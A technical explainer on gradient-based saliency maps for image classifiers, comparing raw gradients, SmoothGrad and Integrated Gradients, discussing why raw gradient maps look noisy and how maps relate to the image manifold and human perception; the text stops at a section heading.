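# Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and raw gradients: which saliency maps of image classifiers match human perception

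## Saliency maps and what it means for one to match human perception

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "gazelle" or "solar dish". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, whose millions of weights give a reader almost no idea why a particular picture received a particular label. A saliency map, or attribution, is one attempt to fill that gap. It gives each pixel a number that should express how much the pixel mattered to the classifier's output, and because there is one number per pixel, the whole map can appear on a screen as a picture beside the original. (Vision scientists also use the phrase for maps of where people look first in a scene. Nobody's eye movements enter into the maps discussed here.)

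The simplest saliency map is the raw gradient, which looks like noise for most classifiers. Two methods published in 2017, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, use the same kind of gradient to produce maps that often look cleaner. Whether a cleaner map is better depends largely on what it is supposed to match.

### From class score to picture

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 brightness values, while a colour picture of 224 by 224 has three values per pixel and so 150,528 values. If the list has *d* values, every possible image is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and nearly all of these images look like television static. Changing one value moves the point along one axis.

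The network turns the point *x* into one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$, which practitioners also call the logit. The class with the highest score wins. A final step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Most of the maps discussed here use the class score rather than the softmax probability. A class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using scores when they generated images typical of a class, and they also used scores for their saliency maps.

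Their case for the gradient starts from a classifier so simple that it needs no explaining. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no such weights, since its score bends and kinks as the image changes. Close to one particular image $x_0$, however, a linear function approximates the score (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

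$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

This list of *d* derivatives is the raw gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel value increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to compute weight updates, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to the image.

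Simonyan and colleagues tried this on a network trained with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Whatever they look like, the maps contained enough information about location to help draw boxes around objects, with an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner used supervision for localisation and their method did not. The published maps are averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, so they are not quite single raw gradients.

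Turning the derivatives into a picture requires deciding what to do with their signs and, for colour images, how to combine the three derivatives at each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the sign depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the standard collection are always white on black, so a positive derivative counts as evidence for the class and the sign is worth keeping, typically shown in red and blue. In photographs the sign depends on context, because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for these images.

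A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the brightest shade goes to them, the map may come out almost entirely black. To prevent this, Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Some methods also multiply the map by the image, which tends to make the map look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph. Multiplying also leaves any pixel with value 0 dark, so if black is 0, a black ball on a white background stays dark however much the classifier relies on it. Anyone comparing two maps by eye is therefore comparing display choices as well as methods.

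The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are all post-hoc methods, which means they are applied to a trained model and don't change it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, stress that it needs only some calls to the ordinary gradient operation. A classifier has the same weights and makes the same mistakes even if its SmoothGrad map looks tidier than its raw gradient.

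### Directions that keep an image looking real

Shifting a handwritten 7 by a fraction of a pixel, or slightly thickening its strokes, produces another 7 that somebody could have written. Making each pixel slightly lighter or darker at random can change the pixel values by the same total amount, but it produces a speckled image unlike any digit a person would write.

Plain distance between pixel values cannot distinguish these changes. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* gives an early example in which the Euclidean distance matches a pattern to the wrong one of two prototypes. The right one differs from the pattern mainly by a rotation and a change of thickness, which should not affect the match.

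The difference is usually described geometrically. On this view, natural images lie near the image manifold, a thin curved surface inside the *d*-dimensional space with far fewer dimensions, *k*. For digits, one can think of those dimensions as position, slant, stroke thickness and so on. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a set of digit images that vary along exactly 10 dimensions in a space of 1,024. The surface is curved because even a sideways shift is non-linear in pixel space. As a stroke moves, pixels switch on ahead of it and off behind it.

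The tangent space at an image $x$ is the flat *k*-dimensional space of directions *v* for which $x + v$ stays close to the manifold when *v* is short. Rotating the 7 by a tiny angle, subtracting the original, and dividing by the angle gives one such direction. The result is zero in the empty background and inside the strokes, and non-zero along their edges, so it looks like a sketch of a 7.

This matters for saliency maps because a map has as many entries as the image, so it is also a direction in which the image can be changed. Adding a little of a map that lies in the tangent space gives something like a slightly different real image, while adding a little of a map at right angles to that space gives the same image with noise on it. Random speckle is almost entirely at right angles to the tangent space, since its length spreads evenly over 1,024 directions and only 10 of them are tangent.

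The manifold remains a hypothesis. Bordt and colleagues cite several empirical studies that support it and add that the exact properties of image manifolds are unknown. In practice, any measured distance from the manifold is a distance from an estimate of it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, for example, treat the set of all pictures that an image generator can produce as the manifold.

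### Where "perceptually aligned gradients" came from

The idea that a gradient might agree with human perception came from work on making classifiers harder to fool. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the label an ordinary classifier assigns. Adversarial training counters this by searching for the small change to each training image that increases the network's loss the most, then training on the changed image. A model trained this way is called robust, and one trained without these changes is called standard.

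Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted gradients for standard and robust models on handwritten digits, small colour pictures and a subset of ImageNet photographs. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, while the standard models' gradients showed no coherent pattern. The evidence was a figure that readers had to judge by eye. The plotted gradients were unprocessed apart from scaling and clipping (to within three standard deviations of the mean, for the photographs).

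Their gradient was also a slightly different quantity from the one defined above. They differentiated the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, and not the class score. For the usual loss, $-\log P_c$ with *c* the correct class, the two have a simple relation:

$$\nabla L = \sum_j P_j \,(\nabla S_j - \nabla S_c)$$

The loss gradient thus contrasts the correct class with the other classes, each weighted by the probability the network assigns to it. Later work has mostly treated the two gradients as interchangeable for this purpose and has continued to find the same visual difference. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) shows it for loss gradients across a range of network architectures.

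*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) coined the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" a year after the observation. The term refers to more than a readable map. It means that repeatedly changing any picture in the direction that raises the score of a target class makes the picture resemble that class. With a standard network the picture only gets grainier, while with a robust one it starts to resemble the target, though not always convincingly. One of the paper's synthetic solar dishes, for example, is several overlapping dishes.

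Kaur and colleagues found that this also works for networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages the network's output over noisy copies of the input. To follow the gradient, they averaged the gradients of the class score over 20 noisy copies, which is the same calculation as SmoothGrad. This doesn't show that SmoothGrad would have the same effect on any classifier, because their network had also been trained on noisy images.

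The term "perceptually aligned gradients" has at least two uses. Some researchers use it for gradients that highlight the features a person would find relevant, and others for gradients that one can follow, step by step, to generate an image. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute the generating use to Kaur and colleagues and the highlighting use to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022). The second attribution seems only half right. Ganz and colleagues define the property as agreement with human perception, but they call it a qualitative trait with no accepted metric, and they test for it by following the gradient and looking at the resulting images.

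Perceptual alignment in one sense does not guarantee it in the other. Generating an image takes many steps, each using a new gradient computed on an increasingly odd picture, whereas a saliency map is a single gradient-based picture computed for one real image. From here on, "perceptual alignment" is used in the highlighting sense, meaning the degree to which a map shows structure that people recognise as belonging to the object or class.

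### Looking right, lying close to real images, and being true

Discussions of saliency maps often conflate three questions: whether the map looks meaningful to people, whether it lies close to the distribution of real images, and whether it is faithful to the model.

Finding out whether a saliency map looks meaningful requires asking people, whereas its closeness to real images can be measured geometrically, given an estimate of the image manifold. Bordt and colleagues hypothesise that the better a map aligns with the manifold's tangent space, the more "structured and explanatory" it will be. A shorter workshop version of their paper replaces "structured and explanatory" with "perceptually-aligned". This is a considerably weaker claim, because a map can be easy to recognise and explain nothing.

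They offer alignment with the tangent space as a necessary but not sufficient criterion, because their own work contains a counterexample. If a random vector, unrelated to any classifier, is projected onto the tangent space, the result will have visible structure and may highlight regions with no bearing on the label. Backgrounds cause a related difficulty. Grass behind a dog can vary naturally, so a map that highlighted the grass could lie in the tangent space and still miss the dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore argue that the relevant surface is narrower, covering only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes.

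Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the model uses, whether or not the map looks sensible. In research on text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness should be treated separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation.

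Checking whether an explanation makes its users more successful also doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights never showed what the model had relied on. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model.

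A map that looks wrong to people may also accurately show what influenced the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, in which Integrated Gradients marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. A test that scored maps by how well they stayed inside a box around the butterfly would give this map a lower score, though the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction. Smilkov and colleagues raise the same possibility about the noise in raw gradients: perhaps the seemingly random pixels are central to the network's decision. If so, a method that removes the noise also removes accurate information about that decision.

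In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to reduce visual noise in saliency maps by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to divide the change in the classifier's output between a baseline image and the actual one fairly among the pixels. The method adds up gradients along the path between the two images, and the pixels' shares sum to the change in output. Neither group stated closeness to the image manifold as a goal, and Bordt and colleagues first measured it for both methods in 2022.

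## Why raw gradient maps of ordinary classifiers look noisy

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each address a different suspected fault in the raw gradient. The noise is easy to reproduce, but its causes are less certain. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that ordinarily trained classifiers still produce noisy, diffuse maps. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues complained that researchers were building new methods on explanations that nobody had rigorously tested. Some of those explanations have since gained better evidence, and several can be true at once.

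### Derivatives that change over invisible distances

Smilkov and colleagues gradually added one sample of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph. The final image looked the same to a person as the original, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed sharply, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. The same pixel could therefore look bright in one map and dark in the map of a visually identical image.

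The usual explanation for the noise is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a component of many image classifiers that outputs $\max(z, 0)$ for an input $z$. A ReLU is either on, with a slope of 1, or off, with a slope of 0. As long as no unit switches, a network of ReLUs and weighted sums is a linear function of the image and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps. The class score stays continuous through these jumps, so the classification can remain steady while the map changes.

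Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how loosely a function's values constrain its derivatives. Suppose that someone adds a small, rapid ripple to the training loss, here written for one pixel value *x*:

$$g(x) = \epsilon \sin(mx), \qquad |g(x)| \le \epsilon, \qquad |g'(x)| \le m\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 but its derivative can change by 10. Two networks that behave almost identically can still have very different gradients, even though real networks contain no such sine wave.

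In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain the problem using the Taylor expansion that justifies gradient maps. The gradient gives each pixel's contribution only if the remainder of the expansion is roughly constant around the image, and in a strongly non-linear network it usually isn't.

A plot of one pixel in one photograph is thin evidence, and Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the role of the ReLU more directly. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero, replacing it with a smooth curve called softplus:

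$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

As $\beta$ increases, this function gets closer to the ReLU. They measured how grainy a map was by averaging its spatial frequencies, weighted by their power. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, this "expected frequency" of the raw gradient was 0.390 (in their scaled units) for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a network with $\beta = 0.9$. Graininess rose with $\beta$ on all the datasets they tried, with ten random starts for each. This is good evidence that the ReLU's sharp bend causes much of the grain, at least in the plain convolutional networks they tested.

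*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting models, also attributes noisy gradient maps to "shattered gradients", meaning gradients that vary strongly over short distances because of activation functions such as the ReLU.

### Important pixels with small derivatives

A class score can depend heavily on a feature and still barely change when that feature changes slightly. Suppose a photograph of a zebra contains far more stripes than the network needs. Fading the stripes slightly would leave the score almost unchanged, so the derivatives with respect to the stripe pixels are close to zero, although removing the stripes would make the score fall sharply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this effect, called saturation, as a basic shortcoming of the raw gradient.

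Saturation explains why an important object may be dark, but it doesn't cause the speckles. It probably makes them more visible, because software scales a map's brightness to its largest values. If the derivatives on the object are tiny, the irregular derivatives elsewhere take up more of the brightness range.

Integrated Gradients was designed partly to address saturation, so if saturation were the main source of the grain, the method's maps should be much smoother than raw gradient maps. On the ReLU network in the softplus experiment, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an expected frequency of 0.396 for Integrated Gradients and 0.390 for the raw gradient. On a larger network trained on ImageNet, the figures were 0.253 for Integrated Gradients and 0.263 for the raw gradient. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by pixel values, which adds fine detail from the photograph and complicates the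 comparison. Still, the results suggest that saturation contributes more to missing signal than to grain.

### Patterns that come from the architecture

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, and some ways of shrinking it create patterns in the gradient. Max pooling divides a grid of values into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. On the backward pass, the position that held the largest value receives the block's whole derivative, and its neighbours get zero. This produces a pattern of isolated spikes that resembles a checkerboard. Average pooling gives a smoother result because it divides the derivative equally within the block. Striding, in which a filter skips positions as it moves across the grid, can also create a regular pattern, because some positions feed into more outputs than others.

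In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient backwards through the widely used network ResNet50 and measured how much of the gradient's power lay in high spatial frequencies. The high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the network cannot have learned this part of the noise from photographs. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced this noise.

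Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the gradient's fine, high-frequency detail carries information. An informative gradient should help predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. A gradient without its high frequencies predicted these changes almost as well as the full gradient, and better than an all-zero, shuffled or random one. They conclude that the high-frequency part is uninformative. However, the test changes the image by steps of finite size, so detail that is correct at the exact image but changes within the step would also appear uninformative.

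Finally, they removed the high frequencies from the gradient and scored the resulting maps. Their measure starts from the order in which a map ranks the pixels. It rewards a map if adding its top pixels to a blank image quickly raises the predicted probability, and if removing them from the real image quickly lowers it. For ResNet50, on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, the scores were as follows (higher is better):

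| Map | Original gradient | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The gains are large partly because Muzellec and colleagues chose each method's cut-off frequency to maximise this same score on other photographs. A second measure, which correlates a map's values with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed (from 0.40 to 0.39 for the raw gradient). Muzellec and colleagues argue that this measure favours high-frequency maps. The filter also helped vision transformers less than it helped convolutional networks, so transformers may have a different source of noise.

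### Directions that training leaves alone

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs on training images. If those images lie near a thin manifold, the loss depends very little on how steep the class score is at right angles to it. A linear classifier shows this exactly. If the score is $w \cdot x$, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of training images:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i a_i x_i$$

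Here $\eta$ is the step size and $a_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of image $x_i$. The part of *w* perpendicular to every training image keeps its random initial values throughout training. The raw gradient of a linear classifier is *w*, so its map is a learned pattern plus noise left over from initialization. Deep networks don't separate the pattern from the noise this cleanly, and a curved manifold spans more directions than its dimension.

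An experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to this situation. They replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the same 10 by 10 patch of random values. An identical patch cannot help to tell the classes apart, and test accuracy hardly changed. Even so, the raw gradient was non-zero on the patch, and SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also gave it non-trivial attribution. Since the patch never varied, training did not push the network to become insensitive to it.

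Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to networks failing to filter out irrelevant features. In 100 correctly classified images, blanking out the internal activations for the object reduced the winning class's lead far more than blanking out those for the background. Yet background activations seemed, by eye, to pass through the ReLUs about as readily as object activations. Kim and colleagues also saw small background values grow as the gradient passed back towards the image, because each layer multiplies what it receives.

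Treating the class score as a model of which images are probable gives another sign that training does not constrain these directions. If $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to the probability density of images in class *c*, then $e^{S_c(x+\eta)-S_c(x)}$ is the density of an image with noise $\eta$ added, divided by the density of the original. (Here $\eta$ is noise, not a step size.) Srinivas and Fleuret found that this ratio was above 1 on average for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100, the version of CIFAR with 100 classes, which means that the network tended to assign noisy images a higher density than real ones.

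### Adding the same function to every class score

Srinivas and Fleuret's best-known argument concerns a freedom that training cannot remove even in directions that real images do take. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the score of every class, so that $\tilde S_j(x) = S_j(x) + g(x)$. The softmax probabilities stay the same:

$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{S_j}} = P_c$$

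The gradients do not:

$$\nabla \tilde S_c = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

For example, let $g(x) = a \cdot x$, where *a* is a picture of a teapot. This adds a teapot to the raw gradient of every class but doesn't change the network's probabilities for any image. Training only compares probabilities with labels, so it cannot favour the version without the teapot. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single class score may reveal little about how the network distinguishes classes, and they advise against using it for interpretation.

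The argument has limits as an explanation of noise. The added term cancels whenever one class score is subtracted from another, so it also cancels in the gradient of the loss. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients and found no coherent pattern in those of standard models, so the added term cannot have caused the noise there. Moreover, a network that could have arbitrary gradients need not have noisy ones.

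Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that ordinary gradients have as much structure as they do. They suggest this is because the density implied by the class scores partly matches the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained one network with an extra penalty designed to make the match worse. It had the noisiest gradients of the four models they compared, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.87%, against 78.01% for the ordinary network.

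### How alignment changes during training

Bordt and colleagues tracked the gradient during training on MNIST32, their dataset of synthetic digits, where the tangent space at each image has 10 dimensions and the full image space has 1,024. They measured the gradient's fraction in tangent space, the length of its projection onto the tangent space divided by its total length. For a random vector, this fraction is about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$.

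The gradient started at this chance level, rose quickly in the early steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Networks trained on random labels also picked up some of the manifold's structure, so the early rise doesn't depend entirely on learning the right classes. The later fall did not occur with adversarial training.

In the linear example above, the part of the gradient outside the span of the images is left over from the start of training. This leftover part cannot easily explain a fraction that rises and then falls. Later training seems either to add to the part outside the tangent space or to shrink the part inside it.

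The finished network classified more than 99% of test digits correctly. The part of its gradient inside the tangent space was on average 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient so, by the Pythagorean theorem, roughly 90% of the gradient's squared length lay outside. When Bordt and colleagues displayed the outside part separately, they saw seemingly unrelated positive and negative spots, whereas the part inside the tangent space had visible structure.

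They also proved that perfect accuracy does not guarantee alignment. Their proof uses artificial data on a closed curve in *d*-dimensional space. A curve is one-dimensional, so its tangent space at each point is the direction of the curve there. This curve is made of straight segments, like a path along the edges of a box. Half its length runs parallel to the first axis and half runs at right angles to it. The label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, $x_1$, and a thin gap around zero separates the classes.

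The classifier is an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Of all such networks, the proof takes the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Wherever there is data, its gradient is

$$\nabla f = \left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}},\, 0,\, \dots,\, 0\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is half the width of the gap. The gradient always points along the first axis. On stretches of the curve that run parallel to this axis, it lies entirely in the tangent space, and on the other stretches it is orthogonal to it. Each case covers more than 49% of the data (the gap and the rounded corners account for the shortfall from half), and the test error is zero.

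The theorem shows what can happen, but classifiers of photographs may behave differently. This gradient also isn't noisy. It correctly identifies the only coordinate that affects the label, even where the gradient is orthogonal to the tangent space, so a badly aligned gradient can still describe a model accurately.

### Noise as an accurate report

The speckles in a real map might be accurate in the same way, if the network really does use scattered pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) shows that networks can do something similar. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, when people could make out nothing in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. These pixels carry real statistical patterns of the benchmark, so a faithful map of a network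 that relied on them ought to look strange. But this doesn't show that the speckles in a raw gradient mark the pixels the network relies on.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a grainy gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information. Their theorem connects the highest spatial frequencies in the gradient with how sharply the network's output changes as pixel values change, for data such as photographs in which neighbouring pixels are similar. The derivation relies on an idealised theory of networks, and they advise caution where that theory fails. The theorem also doesn't show that the network relies on fine detail in the picture, because a network whose output changes sharply with pixel values doesn't necessarily use such detail to tell a gazelle from a dog.

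In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the gradient correctly showed that changing the random patch would change the class score, but the patch could not have helped the network tell the classes apart. The max-pooling pattern in untrained networks is also a real property of the derivative, though those networks had learned nothing about images. Much of the noise may accurately show what the score is sensitive to at one exact input but poorly indicate what the classification is based on.

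Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that smoothing a map can hide what the original network does. They measure this risk by how far a method moves the expected frequency from that of the raw gradient. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 on their ReLU network, the largest change among the methods they tested there, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 on a vision transformer. The raw gradient's gap is zero by definition, so this measure cannot show whether the grain that SmoothGrad removes was information or noise.

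## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image

SmoothGrad keeps the raw gradient but computes it in many places. The method makes copies of an image, adds different random noise to each copy, computes a raw gradient for every copy and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues had seen derivatives fluctuate sharply over invisible distances, and they reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at any single point. For an image *x*, a class *c* and *n* copies, the map is

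$$\text{SG}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The expression on the right means that every pixel value in every copy receives its own random noise, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each copy requires its own backward pass, so a map from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a raw gradient.

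The user has to choose $\sigma$ and *n*. Smilkov and colleagues express $\sigma$ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, 15% noise means $\sigma = 0.15$. Zero noise gives the raw gradient. They found that 10 to 20% noise worked well for photographs, though the best level depended on the image.

They saw little change in the maps when *n* went above 50. This is roughly what we would expect, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. With 50 copies the error is about a seventh of the variation between single gradients, and with 100 copies it only falls to a tenth.

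### The original evidence

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad mainly on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more "visually coherent" than those of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. SmoothGrad helped most when the background was uniform. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background.

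They also looked at images containing two objects that the network could recognise, such as a cat and a dog. For each image they computed a map for each object's class, scaled both maps from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. A good method should mark the cat in one colour and the dog in another. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects better than the other methods in the examples they show.

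Smilkov and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the maps and reported no measurements, on the grounds that nobody knows what the correct map is. Their standard of coherence assumes that the network ignores the background, but a classifier may use it. They acknowledged that their explanation had limits and suggested that the noise might instead sharpen the maps by affecting different textures differently.

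### The gradient of a smoothed score

What the average converges to is much clearer than why it looks better. Define a new score as the average class score over all possible noisy copies of the image:

$$\tilde S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

Changing one pixel of the original image slightly changes that pixel by the same amount in every noisy copy. The average score therefore changes by the average of the individual changes, and the same is true of the derivatives:

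$$\nabla \tilde S_\sigma(x) = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x+\epsilon)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of copies. Swapping the derivative and the average requires that the gradient does not grow too quickly. A network of ReLUs and weighted sums meets this condition because it is made of finitely many linear pieces. The gradient is undefined where two pieces meet, but the probability that a noisy copy lands exactly there is zero.

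In their work on smoothing as a general operation, Zhou and colleagues proved that as the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad converges to the exact gradient of the class score smoothed with a Gaussian. This smoothing averages the score over neighbouring images in pixel space, rather than blurring the map by averaging neighbouring pixels. The noise distribution determines the limit, so speckle that remains after thousands of copies comes from the smoothed score itself, and only a different kind or amount of noise will remove it. Zhou and colleagues also constructed four alternatives to the Gaussian.

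The identity depends on averaging the gradients with their signs. If a pixel's derivative is +4 in half of the noisy copies and −4 in the other half, the signed average is 0, because the smoothed score doesn't depend on that pixel to first order. If absolute values are taken first, the average is 4, and the fluctuations that SmoothGrad should cancel remain in the map at full strength. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a map of averaged absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values after averaging, only for display, doesn't cause this problem.

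The name SmoothGrad covers several calculations that are easy to confuse in practice. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages the signed gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines SmoothGrad as the average of their absolute values. MONAI, a software toolkit for medical imaging, uses 15% noise and 25 copies by default and squares every gradient before adding it to the total. Versions that square the gradients or use their variance are separate methods.

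Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, came to the surprising conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the average as a Taylor series. For a single pixel value with derivative $g(x)$, it begins

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x+\epsilon)] = g(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,g''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,g''''(x) + \dots$$

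The odd terms vanish because positive and negative noise are equally likely. Seo and colleagues found no term in the series that corresponded to smoothing, only the raw gradient and higher derivatives. They suggested that the higher derivatives might make the maps look better.

But the series as a whole is the smoothing. If $g(x) = 4\cos(wx)$, differentiating twice multiplies *g* by $-w^2$, and the terms add up to

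$$4\cos(wx)\left(1 - \frac{(w\sigma)^2}{2} + \frac{(w\sigma)^4}{8} - \dots\right) = 4\cos(wx)\,e^{-(w\sigma)^2/2}$$

This is the same wave with a smaller height. The series is also awkward for ReLU networks. Their higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so applying the series directly would make SmoothGrad identical to the raw gradient. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a smooth function that approximates the network, but they note that computing the series for a real network is infeasible.

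### The same map from scores alone

SmoothGrad has an unexpected connection to a method that uses no gradients at all. LIME, a popular explanation method, changes an input in many random ways, records the model's output each time and fits a simple model to the results. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version for continuous inputs, called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear function by least squares. They proved that, with unlimited samples and the same noise, the coefficients of this function are exactly the SmoothGrad map. Both are equal to

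$$\text{SG}_i(x) = \frac{\text{Cov}\left(S_c(x+\epsilon),\ \epsilon_i\right)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ now stands for the noise on pixel value *i*. With a single pixel value, the proof is one integration by parts. The Gaussian density *p* satisfies $p'(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\, p(\epsilon)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\int S_c'(x+\epsilon)\,p(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = -\int S_c(x+\epsilon)\,p'(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon\, S_c(x+\epsilon)\right]}{\sigma^2}$$

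SmoothGrad gives a pixel a large positive value if noisy copies in which that pixel is lighter tend to get higher scores. The resulting map is the best linear summary of how the classifier scores noisy copies of the image. It may fit those scores poorly, and it need not describe how the classifier behaves on clean images.

The result doesn't cover the standard version of LIME, which sorts features into discrete categories, gives more weight to samples near the original and favours explanations that use few features.

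SmoothGrad also needs much less computation than C-LIME, because each backward pass yields a derivative for every pixel, whereas each C-LIME sample yields a single score. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of *d* for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than *d* itself for C-LIME. A linear fit to a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coefficients, so 50 scores could not determine them. In experiments on synthetic, shopping and finance data, both methods needed far fewer samples than their bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

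Agarwal and colleagues also proved that SmoothGrad is stable. If no gradient of the score is longer than *G*, moving the image by a distance $\delta$ changes the expected map by at most $G\delta/(2\sigma)$. No such bound holds for the raw gradient of a ReLU network, which changes abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off.

For photographs, though, the guarantee is weak. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a 224 by 224 colour image. The change is hard to see, but its length is $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9$. At $\sigma = 0.15$, the bound on the change in the map is about 13*G*. Two vectors no longer than *G* can't differ by more than 2*G* anyway, so the bound adds no information. SmoothGrad may still be stable under such changes, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

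### When smoothing brings a map closer to the tangent space

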